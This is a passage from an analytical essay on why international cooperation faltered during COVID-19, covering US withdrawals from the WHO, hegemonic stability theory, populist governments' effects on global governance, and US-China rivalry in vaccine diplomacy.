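American policy towards the WHO depended much more on the president. The Trump administration suspended funding in April 2020 and gave formal notice of withdrawal in July. Withdrawal takes a year, so Joe Biden could cancel it on his first day as president in January 2021. He also restored the funding.

American funding for the WHO closely followed these decisions. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) shows that voluntary American contributions fell to $105 million in the 2020 financial year and rose to $694 million in 2022. The United States is normally the WHO's largest contributor, but it ranked third over 2020 and 2021. Other donors had partly taken over, which is consistent with Snidal's argument.

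Trump began a second withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The administration declared it complete on 22 January 2026. In CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), officials blamed the withdrawal on the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members' political influence. *US withdraws from the World Health Organisation* (Rigby and Farge, 2026) quotes a senior health official as saying that the United States had no plans to rejoin or even to attend as an observer.

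Whether the United States has legally left the WHO remains in dispute. The WHO holds that a withdrawing country must first pay what it owes. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* put the US debt at $278 million for 2024 and 2025, while Stobbe and Shastri (2026), in *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO*, put it at over $130 million. The State Department refused to pay before the exit.

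Other governments have been reluctant to settle whether the United States has left the WHO. The WHO's executive board avoided the question in February 2026, when only Israel among its 34 members commented on the withdrawal, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May, member states agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million stays unpaid, as Health Policy Watch reported in *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*. That penalty would make little sense if they were sure the United States had already left.

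The second withdrawal is a useful test of Keohane's argument because this time the exit went ahead. The *Fact Sheet* from HHS, the American health department, puts past US payments at an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million in voluntary contributions. Without that money, the WHO cut 22% of its staff positions, by KFF's count. It adopted a budget of $6.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, down 9% from the previous two years.

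The WHO's remaining members approved a 20% rise in their dues for 2026 and 2027. In May 2025, 124 of them voted for a new pandemic agreement, and amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect that September. But a fundraising drive the WHO launched in 2024 has raised only $3.8 billion of its $7 billion target. An institution can evidently survive losing its largest funder and even adopt new rules, but it will have less money to carry them out.

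The United States still pays for some global health work. In July 2026 it released $600 million for Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, but insisted that none of the money reach the WHO, according to Astro Awani's *AS tegas tidak akan salur dana kepada WHO menerusi Gavi* (2026). It has also explored direct agreements with other countries on information about outbreaks. In May 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, invited other states to help create "new institutions", according to Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over 'Historic' World Health Assembly*.

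A network of direct agreements would be a poor substitute for a common system. The United States would need 193 of them to cover every other country that belonged to the WHO before the US withdrawal. If all 194 countries made such agreements with one another, they would need 18,721. Keohane's argument about the difficulty of making agreements is especially strong here, because an outbreak can begin in any of those countries. A new multilateral body could avoid this problem, but only if most countries joined it. The United States may find it difficult to attract them, since its government was one of only three to vote against a United Nations declaration on pandemics that October, according to Raw Story's *'They are going to kill us'* (2026).

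### Why China did not take over

China might have led when the United States would not. In 2017 the political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "Kindleberger trap" for what happens when an established power stops supplying public goods and a rising power does not take over. In the 1930s Britain, the established power, was unable to supply them, and the United States, the rising power, was unwilling. In 2020 the United States was the established power and was able but unwilling, while China's position was less clear.

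Kwan, in *Watch Out for the Kindleberger Trap*, emphasises China's limited ability to lead. In 2024 its economy was 64.2% the size of America's, and its output per person was only 15.5% of America's. Its currency is far less useful abroad than the dollar, partly because its financial markets are less open. China also has territorial disputes with countries whose trust it would need. Saideman argued that leading the fight against an outbreak requires openness, while an authoritarian government's first instinct is to deny bad news and keep it from spreading.

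These limits explain why China could not have replaced the Fed, but they do not explain its modest contributions to the WHO. Matching the average American payments of about $681 million a year would cost China less than 0.004% of its annual output. China has become the largest payer of WHO dues since the United States left, but its voluntary donations stayed low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026).

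In May 2025 China pledged an extra $500 million to the WHO over five years. Even if it pays in full, that is $100 million a year, about 15% of what the United States used to give. In *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Lin (2026) reported that there was still no public record of any payment 17 months later, though this does not prove that China has paid nothing. The same article reports that China has nominated a health official, Song Li, to lead the WHO, so it seems more eager to influence the agency than to fund it.

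Some scholars reject the idea that leadership is missing. *Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* (2025) argues that the United States and China are acting as dual hegemons, with China concentrating on public goods related to trade and the United States on those related to security. Together they encourage other states to keep barriers to trade and investment low. According to an article in India's World, a scholar named McDonagh objects that political and cultural differences are driving the two countries' economies apart despite their shared material interests.

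Even if the dual-hegemon view is right about trade and security, it barely covers health, which could be neither power's speciality. Pu's *Signaling status through public goods* explains the gap more convincingly. Pu argues that China likes to set the agenda but avoids expensive long-term commitments, while the United States concentrates on the areas that hold the international system together and withdraws from those that redistribute money. The Fed's swap lines and the American exit from the WHO fit this pattern well. According to Pu, the result is a lasting shortage of leadership that the two powers do not fill, alone or together.

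### What the theory leaves unexplained

A willing hegemon would probably have improved the response, but it is hard to say by how much. Saideman thought the virus would have escaped anyway, though American leadership could have limited its spread by getting tests out earlier and strengthening the WHO. Leadership helps less when one state's effort is not enough. To control infections in other countries or end their export bans, a hegemon would have to persuade, pay or threaten dozens of governments frightened for their own people.

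The theory's main weakness is that it does not explain why the United States was unwilling to lead. If a state's size determines whether it leads, the theory wrongly predicts that the United States would have led in 2020. Adding willingness as a condition avoids this problem but risks making the theory circular, because scholars can infer a state's willingness from whether cooperation succeeded. To test the theory, they would need to measure willingness before they know how the crisis turned out.

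Friedrichs (2026), in *U.S. Hegemony in the Polycrisis*, looks for the cause in US domestic politics, where conflict makes the country's interventions abroad incoherent and hard to sustain. US policy toward the WHO fits this account, since it reversed when the presidency changed hands in 2021 and again in 2025. But this explains the failure by politics within one state rather than by the distribution of power among states. A populist president's hostility to international bodies, fear of helping China and the need for someone to blame could each explain why a country able to lead chose not to. These explanations compete mainly with one another, because hegemonic stability theory could be right about the effects of missing leadership whatever caused it.

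## Did nationalist-populist governments cause the failure?

The Tony Blair Institute counted 17 populist leaders in power at the start of 2020, close to a record. Populists governed India and Brazil as well as the United States, where Donald Trump was president. If populism makes governments unwilling to cooperate, it could explain both why the United States declined to lead and why other large states did little to make up for it.

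### A thin ideology

Many scholars follow the political scientist Cas Mudde in calling populism a thin ideology. Its only claims are that the people and the elite are opposed and that politics should carry out the people's general will. It is thin because it includes no position on taxes, trade or foreign policy. Populist movements take those positions from other ideologies, such as socialism or nationalism.

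Populism implies no fixed foreign policy. In the 1970s, Latin American populists attacked an economic order that Western governments supported, but they opposed elites more than foreigners. Hostility to foreigners comes from nationalism, which combines easily with populism because a border is a simple way to decide who belongs to "the people".

*Perils of Populism* (Carnegie and Clark, 2023) also defines populists by their opposition to any constraint on the will of the true people. International organisations exist partly to constrain governments, so this comes close to making hostility towards them part of the definition, and a finding that populists are hostile would then prove little. The paper's statistical work mostly avoids this problem because it uses a list of populist leaders compiled by the economists Funke, Schularick and Trebesch. They counted as populist any leader who set the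 people against the elites and claimed to be the people's only true representative.

### Three ways populism could obstruct cooperation

In 2020, political scientists had many theories about domestic politics and international cooperation, but no ready-made theory about populism. Jon Pevehouse (2020) drew on research on other questions to propose three mechanisms by which populism could affect cooperation.

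Populists may discount information from international bodies. Earlier research found that a US president becomes more popular during a military dispute if the United Nations Security Council approves the action. Such approval should mean little to people who see the United Nations as a club for elites, even when it favours their country. Criticism from these bodies should also have less effect, since a populist leader may treat it as something to be proud of.

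Populists may also refuse to delegate authority to unelected officials. Pevehouse noted some evidence against this from an experiment in five European countries, in which people objected more to the content of an international court's rulings than to the court's power to overrule national judges. Populists who think the same way might accept a stronger WHO if they expected to like its decisions.

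Finally, populists may resent how an agreement distributes its gains. They tend to suspect that elites at home will pocket the benefits, and those who are also nationalists dislike seeing foreigners benefit. Pevehouse acknowledged that a nationalist who is not a populist would also object to foreigners benefiting. A government's refusal to send vaccine abroad is therefore poor evidence that it is populist rather than just nationalist.

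The first mechanism doesn't fit the events of 2020 well. It implies that populists would be unusually quick to ignore the WHO's advice, but governments of every kind ignored its advice against travel restrictions.

Pevehouse also warned that causation may run in both directions. Globalisation and the growth of regional bodies such as the European Union may have helped populists win power. If voters had already turned against international institutions, they might have elected populists and also made cooperation harder for any other government. Replacing a populist leader would then improve cooperation less than expected. But leaders can also change public opinion. Before the pandemic, the WHO had wide support among Americans, with little difference between the parties, and Trump's attacks appear to have reduced that support.

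### Missing data

*Global Governance under Populism* (Carnegie, Clark and Zucker, 2024) is the most careful test of how populists treat international bodies, and it focuses on the statistics their governments provide. It argues that populist leaders deprive these bodies of scientific information in two ways. They weaken their own scientific agencies by cutting budgets and replacing experts with loyalists, and they withhold some of the data they still have.

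The researchers took 252 indicators on health, energy and the environment from the World Bank's main database and calculated the share missing for each country in each year from 1990 to 2018. Before any adjustment, 54% were missing under populists and 59% under other leaders. Because many populists govern richer countries, which tend to have better statistics, the researchers compared each country with itself over time and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year. Their fuller models also adjusted for income, democracy, right-wing government and participation in IMF programmes.

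In this comparison, missing data rose under populists by about 7% of a standard deviation, equivalent to three or four more missing indicators out of 252. The effect is small, though about as large as that of a seven-point fall on a 21-point democracy scale.

Carnegie and colleagues then coded by hand where each indicator came from. Governments supplied 48.7% of them directly, and other organisations estimated or filled in the rest. Under populists, missing data rose by 5 to 8% of a standard deviation among the indicators that governments supplied, but did not rise significantly among the others. Their theory predicts this difference, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for the other indicators is imprecise and some of their further checks did find a rise among them. They also found no such effect for non-scientific indicators, most of them economic. This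 is more persuasive, because a government that was merely disorganised would probably have neglected those as well.

To test accuracy, Carnegie and colleagues compared the greenhouse gas emissions that developed countries reported to the United Nations with independent estimates. The gap was about 25% wider under populists. The reported figures were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and independent experts review the reports, so they blame weakened agencies more than deliberate deception.

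Reporting seems to recover within about three years of a populist's departure. The direct test compared the two years before and after a populist left office. Its result was not statistically significant, but it had only 33 observations. Other evidence comes from old editions of the database. Figures still missing two years after the year they described were more likely to appear later if a populist had been in power that year. Either the next government released them or the World Bank found another source.

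The results held when the researchers left out the United States and when they adjusted for how nationalist each government's ideology was. The second check is valuable because nationalism is the most obvious rival explanation. But the researchers acknowledge that no adjustment can rule out every other difference between times when a country elects a populist and times when it doesn't.

These findings provide little direct evidence about COVID-19. The data end in 2018 and cover things like hospital beds and access to handwashing. Even in normal times, 97% of the figures for a given year are missing from the next year's edition, so a database like this cannot show whether a government reported an outbreak within days. Carnegie and colleagues state that populists withheld information about COVID-19 from the WHO, but the article they cite for this in their introduction dates from 2019, before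 the pandemic. Their study does support a more general worry that a country may enter a pandemic with weaker scientific agencies after several years of populist government.

### Less qualified envoys

Populists may also weaken international organisations through the officials they appoint to them. Arias, Carnegie and Clark (2026), in *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*, collected data on the careers of more than 1,600 senior officials whom governments had posted to the United Nations system between 1950 and 2022. They argue that a loyalist with little expertise pleases a populist's supporters and can obstruct decisions from inside. Such appointments do more harm to a poor country, which needs skilled diplomats to win loans and attention, than to a powerful one, which can get its way without them.

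The main analysis covers 730 observations of ambassadors. In a country with an average-sized economy, a populist government was 10.5 percentage points less likely to choose an ambassador with a degree from an elite university, although this estimate is only just significant by a lenient standard. In an economy one standard deviation larger, the gap was 16.6 points wider, at about 27 points. Popul​ist governments in these larger economies also chose ambassadors with about a year and a half less experience at the United Nations.

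The measure of elite education is crude. It covers 11 American and British universities, so an ambassador who trained at Brazil's own diplomatic academy would not count as elite-educated. The examples don't always fit the theory either, since Arias and colleagues open with appointments by the Philippines and Hungary as well as by the United States and Brazil. Still, one of their cases dates from the pandemic. In June 2020, World Bank staff objected when Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, nominated his education minister, Abraham Weintraub, to the bank's board.

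### Health policy at home

Research on populists and COVID-19 mostly concerns how they handled the pandemic at home. *Populism and COVID-19* (Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues, 2021) tracked 42 countries week by week through 2020, 11 of them with populist governments. Deaths were almost 18% above the expected number in the populist-governed countries and about 8% above it in the others. After various adjustments, the gap was still 7 or 8 percentage points.

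The explanation for that gap is less certain. On a standard index of health and containment measures, populist governments scored higher on average than other governments. Bayerlein and colleagues suspected that some of these measures served mainly to consolidate power, so they subtracted a score for violations of democratic standards. Populist governments then scored lower, at 37.6 against 44.4 for the others. But harassing journalists, for example, doesn't change how many schools a government has closed, so the corrected index partly measures how democratic a government is.

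Their measure of public behaviour has a similar flaw. Mobile phone data showed hardly any difference in how much people moved around until the researchers multiplied movement by the share of tests that came back positive. That calculation would make any badly infected country look careless. The researchers claim only to have found correlations, not to have shown cause.

The timing of the measures may explain more than their overall strictness. Kerim Can Kavakli's study of more than 100 countries, *Did Populist Leaders Respond to the COVID-19 Pandemic More Slowly?*, found that populist governments were slow to act in the first months. According to Bocconi University, they were 20 points behind other governments on closures in mid-March 2020 but had more closures than the others by May. Kavakli suggests that they had to keep restrictions longer because they started late.

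Populist leaders also responded to the virus in very different ways. Meyer (2021), in *Did countries with populist leaders suffer more from COVID?*, notes that early commentary concentrated on Trump and Bolsonaro, who both played down the virus. Countries whose leaders did this had more cases and deaths, but denial cannot be the whole explanation, because countries whose populist leaders took the virus seriously and responded in illiberal ways also had more.

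None of these studies measures cooperation. A government can handle the pandemic badly at home and still send vaccine abroad, or handle it well and keep all its masks. Poor control at home does harm other countries, but it is a different problem from refusing to help them. Testing whether populism damaged cooperation requires looking at how populists dealt with other governments.

### Four governments abroad

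Bayerlein and colleagues classify the United States, Brazil, India and Hungary as populist. Their conduct abroad during the pandemic had little in common.

The United States fits the theory best. The Trump administration gave notice that it would leave the WHO, and in September 2020 it declined to join COVAX, the pooled vaccine scheme, citing the WHO's influence over it. This is very close to Pevehouse's second mechanism, since the administration objected to who ran the scheme as well as what it might cost.

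Bolsonaro used similar language but acted on it less. In June 2020 he threatened to follow the United States out of the WHO, but Brazil stayed. It joined COVAX that September, though it ordered doses for only 10% of its population, the smallest share on offer.

Under its populist prime minister, Narendra Modi, India cooperated more than many countries without populist leaders. In March 2020 Modi called a video meeting of South Asian leaders and offered $10 million towards a joint emergency fund. In October, India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend intellectual property rules for COVID-19 products, an idea that Brazil at first opposed. In early 2021 India exported more than 60 million doses of vaccine, some as gifts, and largely stopped exporting them only when a second wave struck at home. India had a huge vaccine industry and probably wanted influence among its neighbours, neither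 of which has much to do with populism.

Hungary bargained with the European Union. It took part in the EU's joint vaccine purchases, but in early 2021 it also bought Russian and Chinese vaccines that the EU's regulator had not approved. In November 2020 Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's budget and recovery fund because the money came with conditions on the rule of law. Viktor Orbán's government evidently disliked the conditions but wanted the money, and the two countries gave way the next month after winning a compromise.

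Populists also helped one another. In April 2020 India relaxed a ban on exports of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that turned out not to work against COVID-19, after Trump asked for supplies and hinted at retaliation. In May the United States sent Brazil two million doses. These cases fit an argument by Mark Copelovitch and Pevehouse that populists still cooperate, but mostly through bilateral deals, which leave them more control. Such deals can deliver pills and ventilators quickly, but they do little for countries that have nothing to offer in return.

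The argument depends mostly on the American case, which is also the hardest to interpret. Trump was a populist, a nationalist and the leader of one side in a deeply divided country. Any of these could explain his attacks on the WHO, and Republican voters may have followed him out of party loyalty. Comparing him with Modi, who is also a populist and a nationalist, suggests that the combination does not reliably make leaders hostile to international cooperation.

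Populism was not necessary for some of the worst failures. The Tony Blair Institute counted 17 populist leaders. Even if all of them restricted exports, at least 63 of the 80 countries and territories that had done so by late April 2020 did it without a populist leader. Rich democracies without populist leaders later bought up vaccines too. Populism better explains open attacks on international bodies, which were rarer and did the most damage when they came from a country that provided a large share of the funding.

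### How organisations resist populists

*Global governance under fire* (Clark and Carnegie, 2026) describes four ways in which international organisations defend themselves against such attacks. They can appease populist leaders or work around them, and they can appease those leaders' voters or work around them too.

Carnegie and Clark's earlier draft gives examples of each. The IMF and the World Bank attached easier conditions to loans for populist governments. When the Trump administration withheld information on energy, the World Bank arranged to get such information from Arab development banks. The IMF dealt privately with Silvio Berlusconi of Italy and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, which spared them embarrassment with voters who had heard them denounce the IMF. In Greece, the IMF and the EU tried to win over the public directly by presenting their reforms as a fight against corrupt elites.

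Such methods work partly because many populists want what the organisations provide. Louis (2026), reviewing the book in *Le populisme à l'assaut de la gouvernance mondiale*, highlights its finding that the leaders who attack the IMF most fiercely in public are also among the keenest to keep taking part. Hungary's behaviour over the recovery fund looks similar.

These defences have drawbacks. Secret dealings make an organisation less open, and concessions reward the governments that complain. Clark told the Kellogg Institute that sidelining a hostile member makes an institution less democratic, since it exists to bring together governments that disagree. Populists can then cite this as proof that their criticism of the institution was right.

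The WHO could not easily use most of these methods in 2020. Carnegie and Clark expect appeasement to work best for organisations with plenty to offer, and the WHO had no large loans to offer the United States. It could work around the Trump administration by turning to other donors, who did replace part of the money. Its technical advice was valuable, but Trump distrusted experts and was unlikely to concede much in return for it.

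Louis regrets that the book does not ask how populist attacks on international organisations differ from those of authoritarian governments. This gap is serious for COVID-19 because the early reports that mattered most were from China's government. Bayerlein and colleagues do not class that government as populist, and it had its own reasons to control what outsiders learned.

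## Did rivalry between the United States and China block cooperation?

Populism cannot explain China's conduct, and China was one of the two states whose cooperation mattered most. Its rivalry with the United States might explain the conduct of both. On this view, each government passed up arrangements that would have saved lives in both countries, because the other might have gained more.

### How a profitable deal can fail

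The argument comes from realism, which holds that states must look after their own safety because no authority stands above them. The realist Kenneth Waltz wrote in 1979 that insecure states ask who will gain more from cooperating, since the one that gains more may use its advantage to damage or destroy the other. The political scientist Joseph Grieco built on this in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Keohane and others had treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, and institutions as a remedy. Grieco objected that a state may refuse a deal even if it is certain its partner will keep every promise, because the partner may gain more.

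He expressed the idea in a formula:

*U = V − k(W − V)*

*V* is what a state gains from a deal, *W* is what its partner gains, and *k* measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. *U* is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco expected *k* to be low between allies and high between enemies, but never zero.

Suppose a deal gives A 10 units and B 6. A gains 4 more than B, so B values the deal at 6 − 4*k*, where *k* is the weight B puts on that gap. If *k* is above 1.5, this value is negative and B refuses, even though it would gain 6. If A gives B 1 of its units, the gains become 9 and 7, the gap shrinks to 2, and B refuses only if *k* is above 3.5. If they split the gains equally, B accepts whatever *k* is.

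A small transfer can therefore rescue a deal. At a *k* of 2, B values the original deal at −2 and the revised one at 3. A's valuation falls from 18 to 13, which is more than the amount transferred, because A also values its lead. A still prefers the revised deal to no deal. In a real example from Grieco, Norway became interested in a planned Nordic economic union partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would support Norwegian industry.

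*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) points out that Grieco's formula allows a state to accept some deals that his description says it would refuse. Grieco wrote that a state will turn down a deal if it expects its partner to gain more. Under the formula, though, a state with a *k* of 0.7 that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and accepts because that value is positive.

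Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco neglected what happens to a state that refuses, matters more for a pandemic. A state that hates to see an ally gain more than it does will still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Suppose that without a deal A and B would each lose 6 to a virus. B then compares 6 − 4*k* with −6, and refuses only if *k* exceeds 3, twice the original threshold. A common danger makes relative gains less of an obstacle, as long as it threatens both sides about equally. If A would lose 10 and B only 6, B would improve its position relative to A by refusing, and the threshold would fall back to 1.5.

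### When a rival's lead is dangerous

Grieco's formula does not explain why *k* is high in one relationship and low in another. Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traces this difference to the constraints that states face. A rival's lead is dangerous if the rival can later use it to do harm, for instance by arming for a war it could win with few losses. If war would ruin both sides, the lead is of little use, and the same two states can cooperate. In the example above, *k* is then a forecast of how much B will eventually lose for each unit of A's lead.

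According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), Powell later complained that scholars on both sides of the debate had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on how secure it is, so the worry itself needs explaining. This matters when applying the idea to 2020 because, without an independent reason to expect a high *k* (strong worry about relative gains), every refusal to cooperate looks like proof that *k* was high.

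Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but has much less effect among many. Suppose the deal between A and B controls a disease worldwide, so that eight other states gain 6 each, and B compares its gain with the average of the other nine. That average is about 6.4, so B is only 0.4 behind and refuses only if *k* exceeds 13.5.

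In a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. Whether that result applies to the pandemic depends largely on which states the United States was comparing itself with. If American officials compared their country only with China, the presence of nearly 200 other states did not weaken their concern about relative gains. Snidal accepted that relative gains may shape cooperation where a few states dominate.

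### Which pandemic gains could last?

If Powell is right, rivalry should have obstructed cooperation mainly where one power could turn its gains into a lasting advantage over the other. Vaccine technology is the most likely example. Messenger RNA vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein, and the same methods may work against other diseases, so a country that masters them gains an industry as well as a vaccine. That would be a good reason to keep the knowledge from a rival. But the companies that owned it also had commercial reasons to keep it from everyone, including America's allies.

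Supply chains could also give a country a lasting advantage. A country that makes most of the world's masks can threaten to cut off a rival in the next emergency. But masks are fairly easy to make, so other countries can weaken this advantage by building their own factories. The mask trade also continued despite the quarrel. In April 2020, the state of Massachusetts flew in more than a million masks from China on a football team's plane.

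An earlier economic recovery was potentially the most valuable gain, because military power depends on wealth. China's economy was growing again by the second quarter of 2020, while America's was shrinking. By the end of March the United States had more confirmed cases than any other country, so it probably had more to gain than China from a successful joint effort. Under Grieco's formula, the state that would gain less has a reason to refuse, which in this case would be China. That prediction seems wrong, because although China was reluctant to share information, it was the United States that gave notice of leaving the WHO. American officials may not have foreseen in February how bad their outbreak would be, but they knew by July, when they gave notice.

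The American objection to new IMF reserves in 2020 looks more like concern about relative gains, if the reason was fear that Iran and China would benefit. But the United States, as the IMF's largest shareholder, would have received more than China, which by the formula should have made the measure more attractive to it. Perhaps American officials thought the reserves would be more useful to their rivals than to the United States, particularly to Iran, which was under sanctions. Or they may have wanted their rivals to get nothing, which is a different motive from fear of falling behind.

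Prestige differs from the other gains because two rivals cannot both come first. Keohane accepted that relative gains can obstruct cooperation over such "positional goods". Both powers cared about prestige in 2020. *Dimensions of rivalry* describes how China began to present its party-led system as better than democracy at handling such a crisis. Each government also tried to damage the other's reputation. *Indo-Pacific Order and Japan–India Relations in the Midst of COVID-19* recounts that on 12 March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the American military might have brought the virus to Wuhan. The next month, Trump claimed to have seen evidence linking the virus to a laboratory in Wuhan.

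### The Security Council and the WHO's name

The contest over reputation also delayed action by the United Nations Security Council. On 23 March 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that people could fight the virus instead. The Security Council, whose resolutions carry more weight than an appeal, did not support him until 1 July.

The United States and China disagreed mainly over whether the resolution should mention the WHO, and either could veto a text it disliked. China insisted that the resolution endorse the agency, while the United States demanded that the text leave it out, according to *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis*. In May, while diplomats were still arguing, Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO, which he called "China-centric".

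The United States and China eventually compromised. Resolution 2532 does not name the WHO but refers to a UN General Assembly resolution that does, SABC News reported. All 15 members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 2532, which called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 consecutive days in armed conflicts, according to the official record of the UN Security Council (2020). By then the WHO had counted 503,862 deaths from COVID-19, according to UN News (2020). "We have really seen the body at its worst," said Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works to prevent wars.

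Relative gains in Grieco's sense explain little of this dispute. The resolution involved no money, vaccine or technology, and praise for the WHO could hardly have made China stronger in a later conflict. The dispute makes more sense as a fight over status and blame, because endorsing the WHO would have implied that Trump was wrong to attack it. A bargain was also possible. An indirect reference to the WHO gave each side part of what it wanted, and diplomats could presumably have drafted it in April.

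The harm done by the delay is uncertain. A month after the vote, International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) concluded that the call for a ceasefire had failed. Council support in the spring might have strengthened the call, but armed groups that ignored the resolution in July might well have ignored one in April.

### Where the masks and vaccines went

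Donations offer a more systematic way to look for rivalry. If rivalry guided donations, political ties should help predict which countries received supplies, even among those with similar needs.

Politics influenced China's early gifts of medical supplies. *China's Foreign Aid Political Drivers* (Telias and Urdinez, 2022) uses data on 537 donations from China and Taiwan to 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean between February and June 2020. China's gifts depended strongly on whether a country had a formal partnership with China and whether it recognised Beijing or Taiwan. This was true of donations from Chinese companies, cities and foundations as well as the central government, although the donors did not seem to coordinate.

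The evidence on vaccines is more mixed. Vadlamannati and Jung (2023), in *The political economy of vaccine distribution and China's Belt and Road Initiative*, tested whether Chinese investment between 2013 and 2019 predicted vaccine deliveries up to August 2021 in 108 members of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and construction abroad. Their delivery records came from a Beijing consulting firm that counted a delivery only after two sources had confirmed it. They calculated that a country one standard deviation higher on the investment measure was 58% more likely to receive Chinese vaccine.

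Two measures of need, COVID-19 deaths and national income, were also significant predictors of which countries received Chinese doses. Democracies were less likely to receive them. Investment alone was a fairly weak predictor. Given one country that received vaccine and one that did not, a model using only investment would rank the recipient higher 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding need, trade, democracy and other factors raised this to only 66%.

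China sold most of the vaccine doses it supplied to other countries. By September 2022, Vadlamannati and Jung report, it had sold 1.91 billion doses and donated 284 million, or about 13% of the total. Latin America accounted for 49% of the purchases in their data but only 11.3% of the donations, while most donated doses went to sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Countries that could pay bought vaccine and many poorer ones received it free, roughly as one would expect if China gave some weight to need. But investment predicted donations more consistently than it predicted sales, so China also seems to have used donations to favour partners.

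The United States sent 88% of its donated doses through COVAX, whose own distribution rules left less room for favouritism. This did not remove politics from American donations. Chae points out in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago that some donations went to high-income countries, although the government said it was helping countries in need.

*Preserve, Pressure, Protect, and Peel* (2025) uses statistics and interviews to compare the two powers' vaccine strategies in 2021 and 2022. It finds that the United States mostly protected countries in need and tried to peel others away from its rivals. China also responded to need, but it rewarded existing partners and pressured opponents as well. Two of the cases are Paraguay and Nicaragua, both long-standing allies of Taiwan. Paraguay's foreign ministry claimed that China had offered doses if the country broke with Taiwan, according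 to *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*. Paraguay kept its ties with Taiwan, while Nicaragua switched its recognition to Beijing in December 2021 and received Chinese vaccine within days.

Some of the evidence that vaccine donations did not follow need is weaker than it looks, because it relies on recent case numbers, which are a poor measure of need. Vaccines work best before an outbreak, and countries that test little report few cases. Think Global Health's *The Politics of Vaccine Donation and Diplomacy* found in 2021 that most recipients were getting more doses than their recent case numbers would justify. Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and Afghanistan, for example, each received between 1.2 and 2.2 million doses while reporting few cases.

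Rivalry over vaccines may even have increased the supply. In May 2021 President Biden announced that the United States would send 80 million doses abroad, and he was open about wanting to counter Chinese and Russian influence, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China coronavirus vaccine diplomacy heats up but can donations sway allegiances?*. The American pledge later grew to 1.1 billion doses. The Lowy Institute's *Towards better vaccine diplomacy* calculated that this was 40% of all the doses governments had promised to donate, and about three for every person in the United States. After the disappointing G7 summit of June 2021, Chatham House's *Vaccine competition may now be the world’s best bet* (2021) argued that developing countries could turn the competition to their advantage.

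Competitive giving by China and the United States was not strictly cooperation, because they did not agree on who would supply which country. Some countries could therefore attract offers from both while others waited. Still, a poor country that both rivals tried to impress was better off than if they had ignored it.

The influence either power gained does not seem to have lasted long. FIIA's *Vaccines as contentious connectivity in the Indo-Pacific* (2022) concluded that the United States and its partners eventually eroded China's early lead in the region. Recipients played the powers off against each other, and some switched to Western vaccines because they feared the Chinese ones worked less well. AidData's *Mapping China's COVID-19 aid footprint* cites research that found China's image improved in some developing countries in Asia and Africa, but not everywhere. But governments could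 not have known this in 2020 and may have competed for influence because they expected it to last.

### What else could explain the hostility

Public insults and competing donations show that the two powers were rivals, but not that either government refused a deal because it feared what the other would gain. Grieco distinguished that fear from the pursuit of status. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they worry about others getting ahead of them, and accepted that only some want to be on top for its own sake. Mistrust and domestic politics could produce the same hostility. Each of these four motives would cause different deals to fail, and different changes might save them.

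| Motive | Deals most likely to fail | What should make a deal acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | Those that would leave the rival stronger later | A more even division of the gains |
| Status rivalry | Those that would give the rival visible credit | Secrecy, or credit for both |
| Mistrust | Those in which cheating is hard to detect | Inspections and better information |
| Domestic politics | Those that a leader's supporters would resent | A change of leader or of public mood |

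The best evidence would be records of what officials said in private. If they estimated how much China would gain from a deal and asked for a larger share, they were probably concerned about relative gains. If they asked for access to laboratories and patient records, mistrust is the more likely motive. If they worried mainly about how an agreement would look, the motive was status or domestic politics, including the rewards at home for blaming a foreign rival.

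One late episode fits a concern for status better than a concern for relative gains. In December 2022, when infections surged in China, the United States offered it vaccines, and China did not accept them. If both governments had been worried about relative gains, the United States would have had little reason to make the offer and China would have had good reason to accept it. But the Chinese government had praised its own vaccines for two years, so accepting an American gift would have been embarrassing. The case is only suggestive, because American officials may have expected China to refuse.

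Much of the failure also did not depend on rivalry. When Italy asked for medical supplies at the peak of its epidemic, no European country was willing to donate them, according to *Addressing COVID-19 during times of competitive politics and failed institutions*. France and Germany had no reason to fear Italy getting ahead of them, and fear of shortages at home is enough to explain their unwillingness. Rivals can also cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against smallpox.

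Rivalry with China cannot by itself explain the United States' withdrawal from the WHO during Trump's first term, because Biden reversed it in 2021 while the rivalry continued. But Biden's government still treated vaccine donations as a contest with China, and the two powers ran separate programmes. Rivalry is a more convincing explanation for that separation, which continued after the change of president.

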